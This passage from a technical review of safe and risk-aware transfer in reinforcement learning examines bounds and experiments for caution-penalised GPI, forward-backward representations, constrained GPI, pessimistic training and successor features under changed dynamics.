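Q̃^opt(s, a) − Q̃^π(s, a) ≤ min over i of (2/(1−γ)) × max|r − r_i| + (4L + K)c,

where r_i is the reward of source task i. K is the largest possible size of ρ, and L limits how fast ρ can change. If the entries of two occupancy measures differ by a total of t, their penalties may differ by at most Lt.

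The theorem assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, that the agent knows every Q_i and ρ(d_i) exactly, and that each source policy is optimal for its own task. The proof in the appendix also assumes, though the theorem doesn't state it, that a policy's penalty is almost the same whether measured from a state or from the next state in the run. This holds automatically if each policy has one fixed penalty, as in the scoring rule. It can fail badly if the agent recalculates the penalty at every state, because a policy's future from one step outside a danger zone may be very different from its future when it is about to leave the zone.

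Under these assumptions, the usual GPI argument shows that

Q^π(s, a) ≥ Q_i(s, a) − cρ(d_i)

for every source policy. The left side is the combined policy's plain expected return, without its own penalty. The argument therefore never limits how much time the new policy spends in danger. To reach a statement about Q̃, the proof assumes the worst and subtracts the largest penalty possible, which is where Kc comes from.

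This bound is weaker than the one for ordinary GPI, which ignores caution. Ordinary GPI's loss in expected return is at most the first term of the bound. The entries of any two occupancy measures differ by at most 2 in total, so the penalties of any two policies differ by at most 2L. Ordinary GPI therefore satisfies the same inequality with 2Lc in place of (4L + K)c. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it shows that their theorem gives no reason to expect CAT to be safer than ordinary GPI.

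The theorem also doesn't cover the barrier penalty without further restrictions. The barrier and its slope both go to infinity as x approaches δ, so no finite K or L exists. Zhang and colleagues' sample bound has a similar gap because it also assumes a bounded slope. A designer could close both gaps by excluding policies near the limit, but for CAT the combined policy would also have to stay away from the limit, and its exposure isn't known in advance.

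### New danger zones in a grid and an arm task

The experiments are more favourable to CAT. In their opening example, El Hajj Chehade and colleagues transferred two policies trained with a mean-variance objective to a grid with an additional danger block. Mean-variance transfer started in the wrong direction and failed in 80 per cent of runs. Risk-neutral transfer headed for the goal along the edge of a block and failed in about 15 per cent of runs, because random movements pushed the agent into the block.

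They conclude that risk-aware source policies can make transfer worse, and the example supports this. Their claim that the 2021 method requires such policies is too strong, because its first theorem does not assume them.

The main grid test used three risk-neutral source policies, two of which crossed the danger block. The reward was 0.3 for entering an ordinary cell, −0.8 for a danger cell and 10 for the goal. CAT used the barrier with δ = 0.5, and the baseline replaced it with the variance of the return. Across ten target tasks with different arrangements of danger cells, CAT behaved cautiously in almost all, while the baseline failed to do so in six. A variance penalty also penalizes uncertainty about when the agent will reach the goal, which may be why the baseline sometimes never found it.

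These results are drawn paths, without failure rates. The ten tests also have no version with c = 0, and ordinary GPI may have avoided many of the danger cells because they already carry a negative reward. The barrier at δ = 0.5 is also mild, since raising x from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.22 to the penalty.

The second test used the Reacher arm, with four source policies, one target and a rectangular danger zone absent during training. The arm failed if its tip entered the zone. Over 100 runs at c = 5, CAT failed far less often than risk-neutral transfer but finished slightly further from the target on average. The failure rates appear only in a bar chart.

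This experiment has only one target and one zone, but unlike the 2021 and 2022 experiments, it includes a hazard that appears after training. To score a stored policy, the agent must know how much time that policy spends in the new zone. The designer could estimate this from recorded runs or a simulator. If the agent has to run each policy on the target instead, the transfer is no longer zero-shot, and the runs may be dangerous.

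El Hajj Chehade and colleagues also tested a grid without randomness, where a mean-variance agent behaved exactly like a risk-neutral one because no policy's return had any variance. An occupancy penalty can still discourage visits to the danger zone in such a grid, as can SFT-CoP's constraint.

### One long exposure or many short ones

An occupancy measure discards the order of events. Suppose a robot's motor fails after five minutes of continuous heat. One policy visits a furnace ten times for a minute each, and another visits once for ten minutes. If we ignore discounting and the policies are otherwise alike, they have the same occupancy measure, so every caution function gives them the same penalty. To distinguish them, the designer would have to expand the state to include the number of minutes since the robot last cooled down.

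The measure also averages over runs, so it can't distinguish the steady warehouse robot from the erratic one. This especially weakens the barrier. If a policy spends 60 per cent of its time in danger in half of its runs and none in the rest, its average is 30 per cent. With a limit of δ = 0.5, its penalty is a modest 1.61, even though half of the runs exceed the limit.

An agent could instead calculate the penalty for each run and average the results. Here that average would be infinite. For a convex ρ, the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty on the average occupancy, so averaging run by run is the more cautious choice. Wiltzer and colleagues' distributional successor measure stores the separate records this calculation needs. Bagatella and colleagues point to research that optimises such finite-run objectives directly, though their method uses the average occupancy.

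### A policy for every reward

CAT has a penalty for each of its stored policies but runs a different policy. An agent could avoid this problem by scoring complete policies and running the best one unchanged. To do this well, it needs many policies and a quick way to estimate the occupancy measure of each.

Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier developed in 2021, provide both. They start from the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′), the share of discounted time that policy π spends in s′ after starting with action a in s. FB approximates it by a dot product of two short vectors:

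M^π(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a)·B(s′).

F summarises where a starting point leads, and B summarises each destination. If we treat each state-action pair as a destination, a full table for 10,000 pairs has 100 million entries for one policy. With vectors of length 50, F and B together have one million entries.

To use FB on a new task, the agent multiplies B at each destination by the reward there and sums the results to get a vector z. The value of an action is then F(s, a)·z, up to a constant scale. B therefore corresponds to the features φ, F to the successor features ψ, and z to the weights w. The agent learns B from data, which Di Ventura and colleagues consider an advantage because it avoids the need for a separate method of learning features.

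FB also trains a policy π_z for every z, each with its own F. Each π_z must take the best action for the reward that z represents. If the factorisation is exact for every z, the agent can calculate z for any reward and immediately have an optimal policy.

This works for ordinary rewards, which always have an optimal deterministic policy, but a penalised objective may not have one. Bagatella and colleagues' simplest counterexample has one state and two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally. A policy that always picks the same action gets the lowest possible score. The constrained problem with policies A and B had the same difficulty.

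### Searching 1,024 candidates

Bagatella and colleagues' Soft FB covers general utilities, meaning any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. These include imitating an expert's behaviour, exploring as evenly as possible and many caution penalties. During training, the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly. The length of z controls the size of this bonus: z = 0 gives a uniformly random policy, and lengths near 1 give almost deterministic ones.

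The paper proves that, with exact representations, this family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one for any general utility. The proof has two steps:

1. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its probability under π. With the randomness bonus, the agent's objective is then minus the discounted divergence from π, which is highest when the agent copies π exactly. Every such policy is therefore the solution to some training task.
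2. Take the best policy for the utility and replace a fraction α of its choices with uniformly random ones. The result is in the family by the first step. Its occupancy measure differs from the optimum by a total of at most 2α/(1−γ), so the loss in utility vanishes as α shrinks.

The small random fraction matters for safety because a robot that takes a forbidden action with probability 0.001 at each step has a 39 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 500 steps. This risk can be acceptable under a moderate limit, but not under a complete ban.

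The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right z. Soft FB samples 1,024 candidates, estimates the occupancy measure of each, calculates its utility and runs the best one. The estimates can come from F and B or from a separate generative model that samples the states a policy will visit. Because the search scores whole policies, it doesn't need GPI or an additive objective.

If each estimate is off by at most ε, the chosen candidate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, as when an agent picks a single stored policy by its CVaR. But near a barrier, a small error in x can make ε very large, and picking the highest of 1,024 estimates favours candidates whose values are overestimated. A cautious designer would reject candidates whose estimated exposure is close to the limit.

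In a simple environment where the agent moves once to a point on a plane and stays there, Bagatella and colleagues compared FB and Soft FB over three training runs. With the generative model, the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random expert | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exploration | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Doing well on the worse of two rewards | 0.79 | 0.96 |
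| Constrained reward | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The constrained score is weak evidence because its 95 per cent margin is ±0.52. Without the generative model, Soft FB scored 0 on the same objective. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual results was only 0.40, compared with 0.96 for the generative model.

They then used four standard simulated tasks, with 3 million training steps on recorded data. Soft FB was much better than FB at exploring and imitating when the objective included actions as well as states. On constrained objectives it made little difference, as these average scores with the generative model show:

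| Task | Random policy from FB | FB search | Soft FB search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Cheetah | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Quadruped | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Maze | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Outside the maze, the confidence intervals for Soft FB overlap with those for a randomly chosen FB policy.

On the plane, the agent had to maximise its time near a goal while keeping it below 90 per cent. In the four simulated tasks, it had to move fast in one direction while sometimes moving the other way, which any brief backward movement satisfies. None of these requirements is a safety constraint. Soft FB could apply a danger-zone penalty to its candidates without retraining, but Bagatella and colleagues did not test one.

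## 2022–2026: errors in learned values and changes in the environment's dynamics

Soft FB and GPI both choose whatever has the highest estimated value. The GPI guarantees assume that these estimates are within ε of the true values in every state and that the target task has the same dynamics as the source tasks. If either assumption fails, the agent may choose a policy because it has underestimated that policy's dangers.

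### Picking the best-looking policy

The erratic warehouse robot has a 35 per cent chance of looking hazard-free after ten test runs, and an engineer would then rank it as safer than the steady one. Now suppose the engineer has stored one steady policy and several erratic ones, and gives each of them ten test runs. The chance of being misled rises quickly with the number of erratic policies:

| Erratic policies in the library | Chance that at least one looks hazard-free |
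|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

Each erratic policy's estimated cost would average 1 over many sets of tests, so the individual estimates are unbiased. Picking the best-looking result introduces a bias, which reinforcement-learning researchers call maximisation bias.

At every step, GPI picks the action with the best estimate, so with ten stored policies and nine actions it compares 90 estimates. The first theorem of Barreto and colleagues still holds, because ε bounds the largest error. But a designer can't assume that errors will cancel out when the agent keeps selecting those that make a policy look better than it is. When choosing among whole policies, the designer can simply test the chosen policy again on fresh runs before relying on its estimated cost.

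With a heavy penalty on the hazard, errors in ψ cause larger errors in value. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) considers agents that learn the features and task weights as well as ψ. Its error bound multiplies the error in ψ by the length of the target's weight vector, and adds terms for the distance between tasks and for a poor fit to the reward. If the predicted number of hazard steps is off by 0.2, the value is off by 0.2 when the penalty is 1 per step, and by 10 when it is 50. Proposition 1 of SFT-CoP contains a similar factor, and Feng and colleagues leave improving their bound to future work.

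### Bounding the value of an untrained policy

An agent can also use a neural network to predict the successor features of policies it has never trained. Universal successor features approximators (USFAs) do this from a description of the policy. For a new task, the agent can therefore get a prediction for that task's optimal policy. The prediction may be badly wrong if the task is unlike those in training. For example, a network trained to approach certain goals may fail when the agent has to stay away from them.

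Kim and colleagues limit these errors with constrained GPI, whose constraints apply to value estimates and not to safety costs. Suppose the target's weights are a combination of the source weights, w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …, where the coefficients may be negative. With exact source values, the optimal value on the target lies between two limits:

- The lower limit is the highest value that any source policy achieves on the target, since the optimal policy must do at least as well.
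- The upper limit is a sum over the source tasks. A task with a positive coefficient contributes α_i times its own optimal value, because no policy can do better on it. A task with a negative coefficient contributes α_i times the lowest value that any policy could have on it.

If the source values contain errors, the limits widen accordingly. In the ore-and-wood example, the source tasks pay for only ore or only wood and the target pays for both. At the first stop, the limits are:

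| First move | Lower limit | Upper limit | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Right | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

If the network estimates 4 for going right, constrained GPI lowers this to 2.5. For going left, it raises any estimate below 3 to 3. The robot therefore goes left whatever the network predicts.

The upper limit is looser when a task penalises something that the source tasks rewarded. Suppose each unit of wood now gives a reward of −1. Kim and colleagues use the lowest possible reward at every step as the worst case, which here means collecting no wood. This gives an upper limit of 0.5 for going right, but the true optimal value is −0.5 because the robot can't go right without collecting wood. They suggest learning the worst case for each state and action instead.

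They tested the method in Scavenger, an 11-by-11 grid with 20 objects in two or four classes. Each source task rewarded one class, and each target task assigned +1 or −1 to every class. Constrained GPI scored higher than ordinary GPI with the same trained networks, and no further training was necessary. The researchers also counted how often the limits changed the highest value estimate or the resulting action:

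| Object classes | Raised by the lower limit | Reduced by the upper limit | Action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 43% | 22% |
| 4 | 6% | 47% | 21% |

The upper limit was active more often, as expected if taking a maximum favours overestimates. Constrained GPI also did better in DeepMind Lab, a simulator where the agent sees a room in first person. All the methods did much worse when agents trained on nearby goals had to reach distant ones, but constrained GPI kept its advantage.

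The method wouldn't have helped the engineer with the warehouse policies. It treats the source values as accurate, and in practice Kim and colleagues leave the error terms out of the limits. If the agent uses only its source policies, constrained GPI makes the same choices as ordinary GPI. Kim and colleagues suggest training several networks and using the differences between the networks' predictions to estimate the missing errors.

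Kim and colleagues consider only expected return, but their upper limit also holds for the entropic utility with negative β and for CVaR, because neither can exceed the mean. It holds only if the source values come from policies that are optimal for expected return. The limit does not account for rare losses, so it may be far above the true utility.

### Pessimism about missing actions

Value errors are especially large when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) traced these errors in forward-backward (FB) representations to the training target, which uses the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. If the dataset doesn't include that action in that state, no observation corrects an overestimate of its value. The policy then chooses the action because of the error, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

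In a simple maze, predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, even though the resulting policies earned little. Jeen adapted a remedy from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning a single task from recorded data. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

α × (average value of sampled actions − average value of actions in the data).

Training then lowers the values of actions that look good but are missing from the data. Jeen applies this across the range of tasks the network trains policies for, since the target task isn't known in advance.

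In one test, the agent had to reach two goals in a maze after training on data with every leftward move removed. Ordinary FB overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal, while the pessimistic version reached both. The pessimistic versions also did better overall on a larger set of simulated tasks, and their advantage grew as the dataset shrank. Jeen found that pessimism did not reduce performance on large, varied datasets.

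The same principle applies to the warehouse policies. If the policy that looks hazard-free had a 26 per cent chance of a bad run, it would still produce ten clean runs in a row about 5 per cent of the time. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence should therefore allow for a cost of up to 2.6 steps for that policy. If the steady policy has completed 1,000 runs with 1 step each, the same calculation allows for a cost of only about 1.03 steps, even if an unseen bad run had a cost of 10. The engineer would then choose the steady policy.

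However, Jeen's penalty doesn't perform this calculation. It discourages actions missing from the data, but an action that appears often keeps its value even if the data contain none of its rare disasters.

### Learning the price of a hazard

An agent that has to learn the safety weights w_c from experience can't put a price on a new hazard until it meets one.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, studied this kind of learning for rewards. Their agent has a network that can produce a policy for any reward weights, but it observes rewards only by acting. At each step it estimates the weights by regression, then looks for the policy that maximizes estimated return plus an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for policies that would visit features whose weights are still uncertain.

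Suppose each feature marks one region of a floor. With a regularisation constant of 1, the uncertainty for a region after n visits is 1/√(1 + n). This is 0.1 after 99 visits and 1 after none, so the agent receives ten times the bonus per unit of time in an unvisited region as in one visited 99 times. The estimated weight of an unvisited region is 0, so if the region is hazardous, the agent has no reason to avoid it and a strong incentive to enter. After one visit at a cost of 1, the regression estimates the cost at only 0.5, and the estimate takes nine visits to reach 0.9.

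Bagot and colleagues' objective has no separate safety cost, so this isn't a failure at the task they set. But a designer who used the same rule to learn w_c would be rewarding the agent for finding hazards by entering them. Reversing the bonus would make the agent treat unknown regions as costly and stay out of them, but it might then never learn that some are harmless.

Labels from people may be a better source of information. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* treats finding the weights as a supervised learning problem, and the examples needn't come from the agent's own visits. A warehouse manager could mark hazardous floor in old recordings, and the agent could estimate w_c from those labels before it moves. This works only if the features distinguish the hazardous floor from the rest.

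### What risk aversion guarantees when the dynamics change

The entropic utility offers some protection against different dynamics. Let P be the distribution over whole runs that a policy produces under the source dynamics, and let Q be any other distribution over runs (in this formula Q is not an action value). For negative β,

U_β[R] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| }.

The KL divergence measures how far Q departs from P. One can picture an adversary who makes bad runs more likely but is penalized for every departure from P. A more negative β reduces this penalty, so the adversary can make bad runs even more likely.

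To derive the formula, multiply the probability of each run by exp(−|β|R) and rescale the results to sum to one. Call this distribution Q*. The definition of the divergence then gives

E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| = U_β[R] + KL(Q‖Q*)/|β|.

The last term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is U_β[R]. Now let Q be the distribution over runs that the same policy produces under the target's dynamics. Because the minimum can't exceed any particular case,

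E_Q[R] ≥ U_β[R] − KL(Q‖P)/|β|.

This is a lower bound on expected return under dynamics that the agent has never experienced. For example, suppose the erratic robot's chance of a bad run doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Its expected return is then −2. The divergence is 0.044, which gives these bounds:

| β | Utility under the old dynamics | Deduction for the change | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
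| −0.01 | −1.05 | 4.44 | −5.49 |
| −0.1 | −1.59 | 0.44 | −2.03 |
| −0.5 | −5.51 | 0.09 | −5.60 |

At β = −0.1 the bound is almost exact. A smaller |β| makes the deduction large, and a larger |β| lowers the utility itself, so the best value depends on how much change the designer expects.

The divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so it grows with the length of the run. If a robot's chance of slipping at each step doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, each step adds 0.044. At β = −0.1, the deduction is 15.5 over 35 steps and 222 over 500. In a task whose only reward is 20 for reaching the goal, the deduction equals the whole reward after 45 steps. If the new environment allows something that was impossible in the old one, such as hitting a new wall, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

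For a combined policy, the designer first subtracts the estimation loss in the risk-aware GPI theorem and then the deduction for changed dynamics. The result bounds only the mean under the new dynamics.

The mean-variance score used in RaSFQL doesn't provide this guarantee. If the robot that loses 100 once in a thousand runs becomes fifty times as likely to do so, its expected return falls to −5. At β = −0.1 the deduction is 1.5, so substituting the score of −0.6 for the utility gives a lower bound of −2.1, which is above the actual expected return. The exact utility of −31.4 gives a valid bound of about −33, but that is too low to be much use.

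### Robust Successor Features

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, adapt the agent's estimates to the new dynamics directly. They assume that transition probabilities, like rewards, are linear in known features:

p(s′|s, a) = g(s, a, s′)·p.

The vector g describes basic kinds of dynamics, and the weights p describe how a particular environment mixes them. For a robot on a warehouse floor, the two kinds might be "the wheels grip" and "the wheels slip". If the robot slips on 10 per cent of moves, p = (0.9, 0.1).

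For each state and action, the agent stores a matrix Θ instead of the vector ψ. Each row corresponds to one kind of dynamics and each column to one reward feature. On a new task with dynamics weights p and reward weights w, the agent estimates the value as pᵀΘ(s, a)w.

This estimate is exact only for the first transition. The "slip" row of Θ lists the expected feature totals if the next move slips and every later move follows the source dynamics. Changing p reweights the rows, which corrects the next move but not the later ones.

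Suppose a robot makes 20 moves, and each slip puts it in the hazard for one step without affecting later moves. If the chance of slipping is 10 per cent in the source environment and 30 per cent in the target, the true expected cost in the target is 6. The estimate is 0.3 for the first move and 0.1 for each of the other 19, or 2.2 in total. Under a limit of 3, the agent would accept a policy whose true expected cost is twice the limit.

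The network that learns Θ also takes the source dynamics as an input. The agent can therefore get predictions under the target's p by using it as the input instead. This removes the mismatch but depends on how well the network generalises.

The paper's main theorem extends the second GPI theorem to changed dynamics. For source task i, with reward weights w_i and dynamics weights p_i, the mismatch is

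κ_i = min(2, L‖p − p_i‖),

where L depends on the size of the dynamics features. The differences between the two tasks' next-state probabilities add up to at most κ_i for any state and action. The loss against the optimal policy is then at most

(2/(1−γ)) × [ φ_max × min over i of (‖w − w_i‖ + κ_i‖w_i‖/(1−γ)) + γφ_max‖w‖ × (max over i of κ_i)/(1−γ)² + ‖w‖ρ ],

where ρ is the largest error in the learned Θ. If all the dynamics match, every κ_i is zero and the bound reduces to the familiar one.

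The minimum requires only one source task to resemble the target, but the maximum requires every stored policy to come from similar dynamics, because GPI may follow any of them. One policy from a very different environment therefore weakens the guarantee, even if the library also contains a perfect match.

The bound's constants are large. At γ = 0.9, with identical rewards and a perfectly learned Θ, the bound reaches the largest possible loss once κ is 0.01 for every source task. A κ of 0.01 corresponds to moving half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another.

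Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a 3-by-4 grid with a reward of +1 in one final cell and −1 in another. The agent moves as intended with some probability and otherwise slips sideways. They trained on four environments that combined probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 with step rewards of −0.02 and −0.2. They then tested 620 combinations, almost all within the training range, and told the agent the true weights each time. Policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent picks the optimal action:

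| Method | Mean value error | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Successor Features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Same method, trained on dynamics changes only | 0.263 | 91.3% |
| Same method, trained on reward changes only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Universal successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |

Universal successor features were trained on the same four environments, so the advantage doesn't come from more varied data. The version trained only on dynamics changes had the largest value errors but the second-best policies, because errors that leave the ranking of actions unchanged don't change the policy. The accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, so a wrong move beside the −1 cell lowers it no more than a small detour elsewhere.

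Despite its name, the method maximises expected return for the dynamics it is given, not worst-case return. It has no safety constraint and gives no guarantee about the tail of the return distribution. Nikulski and colleagues call the longer routes that agents take on slippery grids risk-averse, but those routes also have the highest expected return.

### Identifying new dynamics from a short trajectory

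In practice, the new dynamics weights may be unknown. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) let the agent infer a description of the dynamics from a short trajectory without rewards.

They first showed why ordinary FB performs poorly with data from several environments. If a door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, FB averages over the futures in its training data. The resulting policy can be wrong for every layout, including the ones in that data.

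Their Belief-FB method adds a transformer that uses the trajectory to summarise the dynamics as a vector h, which the forward network F takes as an extra input. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training policies' task vectors from a region around h, so policies for different dynamics occupy separate regions and interfere less.

The researchers compared these methods on dynamics absent from training, using new room layouts, mazes, wind directions and friction levels. They also tested an FB agent that received an exact label for each training environment:

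| Unseen environments | FB | FB with environment labels | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Point-mass maze | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ant in wind | 250 | 50 | 550 | 640 |
| Object manipulation, low friction | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The labelled agent did very well in its training environments, scoring 780 in the wind task, but its labels were useless in new environments. Rotation-FB scored 740 on the training winds and 640 on new ones, so it had evidently learned something general about wind direction.

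These scores measure average return, and Bobrin and colleagues include no safety cost. The agent also has to act in the new environment before it can adapt. In the two domains where they varied the length of the trajectory, the agent performed poorly with less than a full episode of 100 steps, all taken by a random policy. If each random step had a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, the agent would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident before it began the task. A designer could use a cautious policy to collect the trajectory, but if that policy avoids slippery floors, the trajectory may not show how slippery they are.
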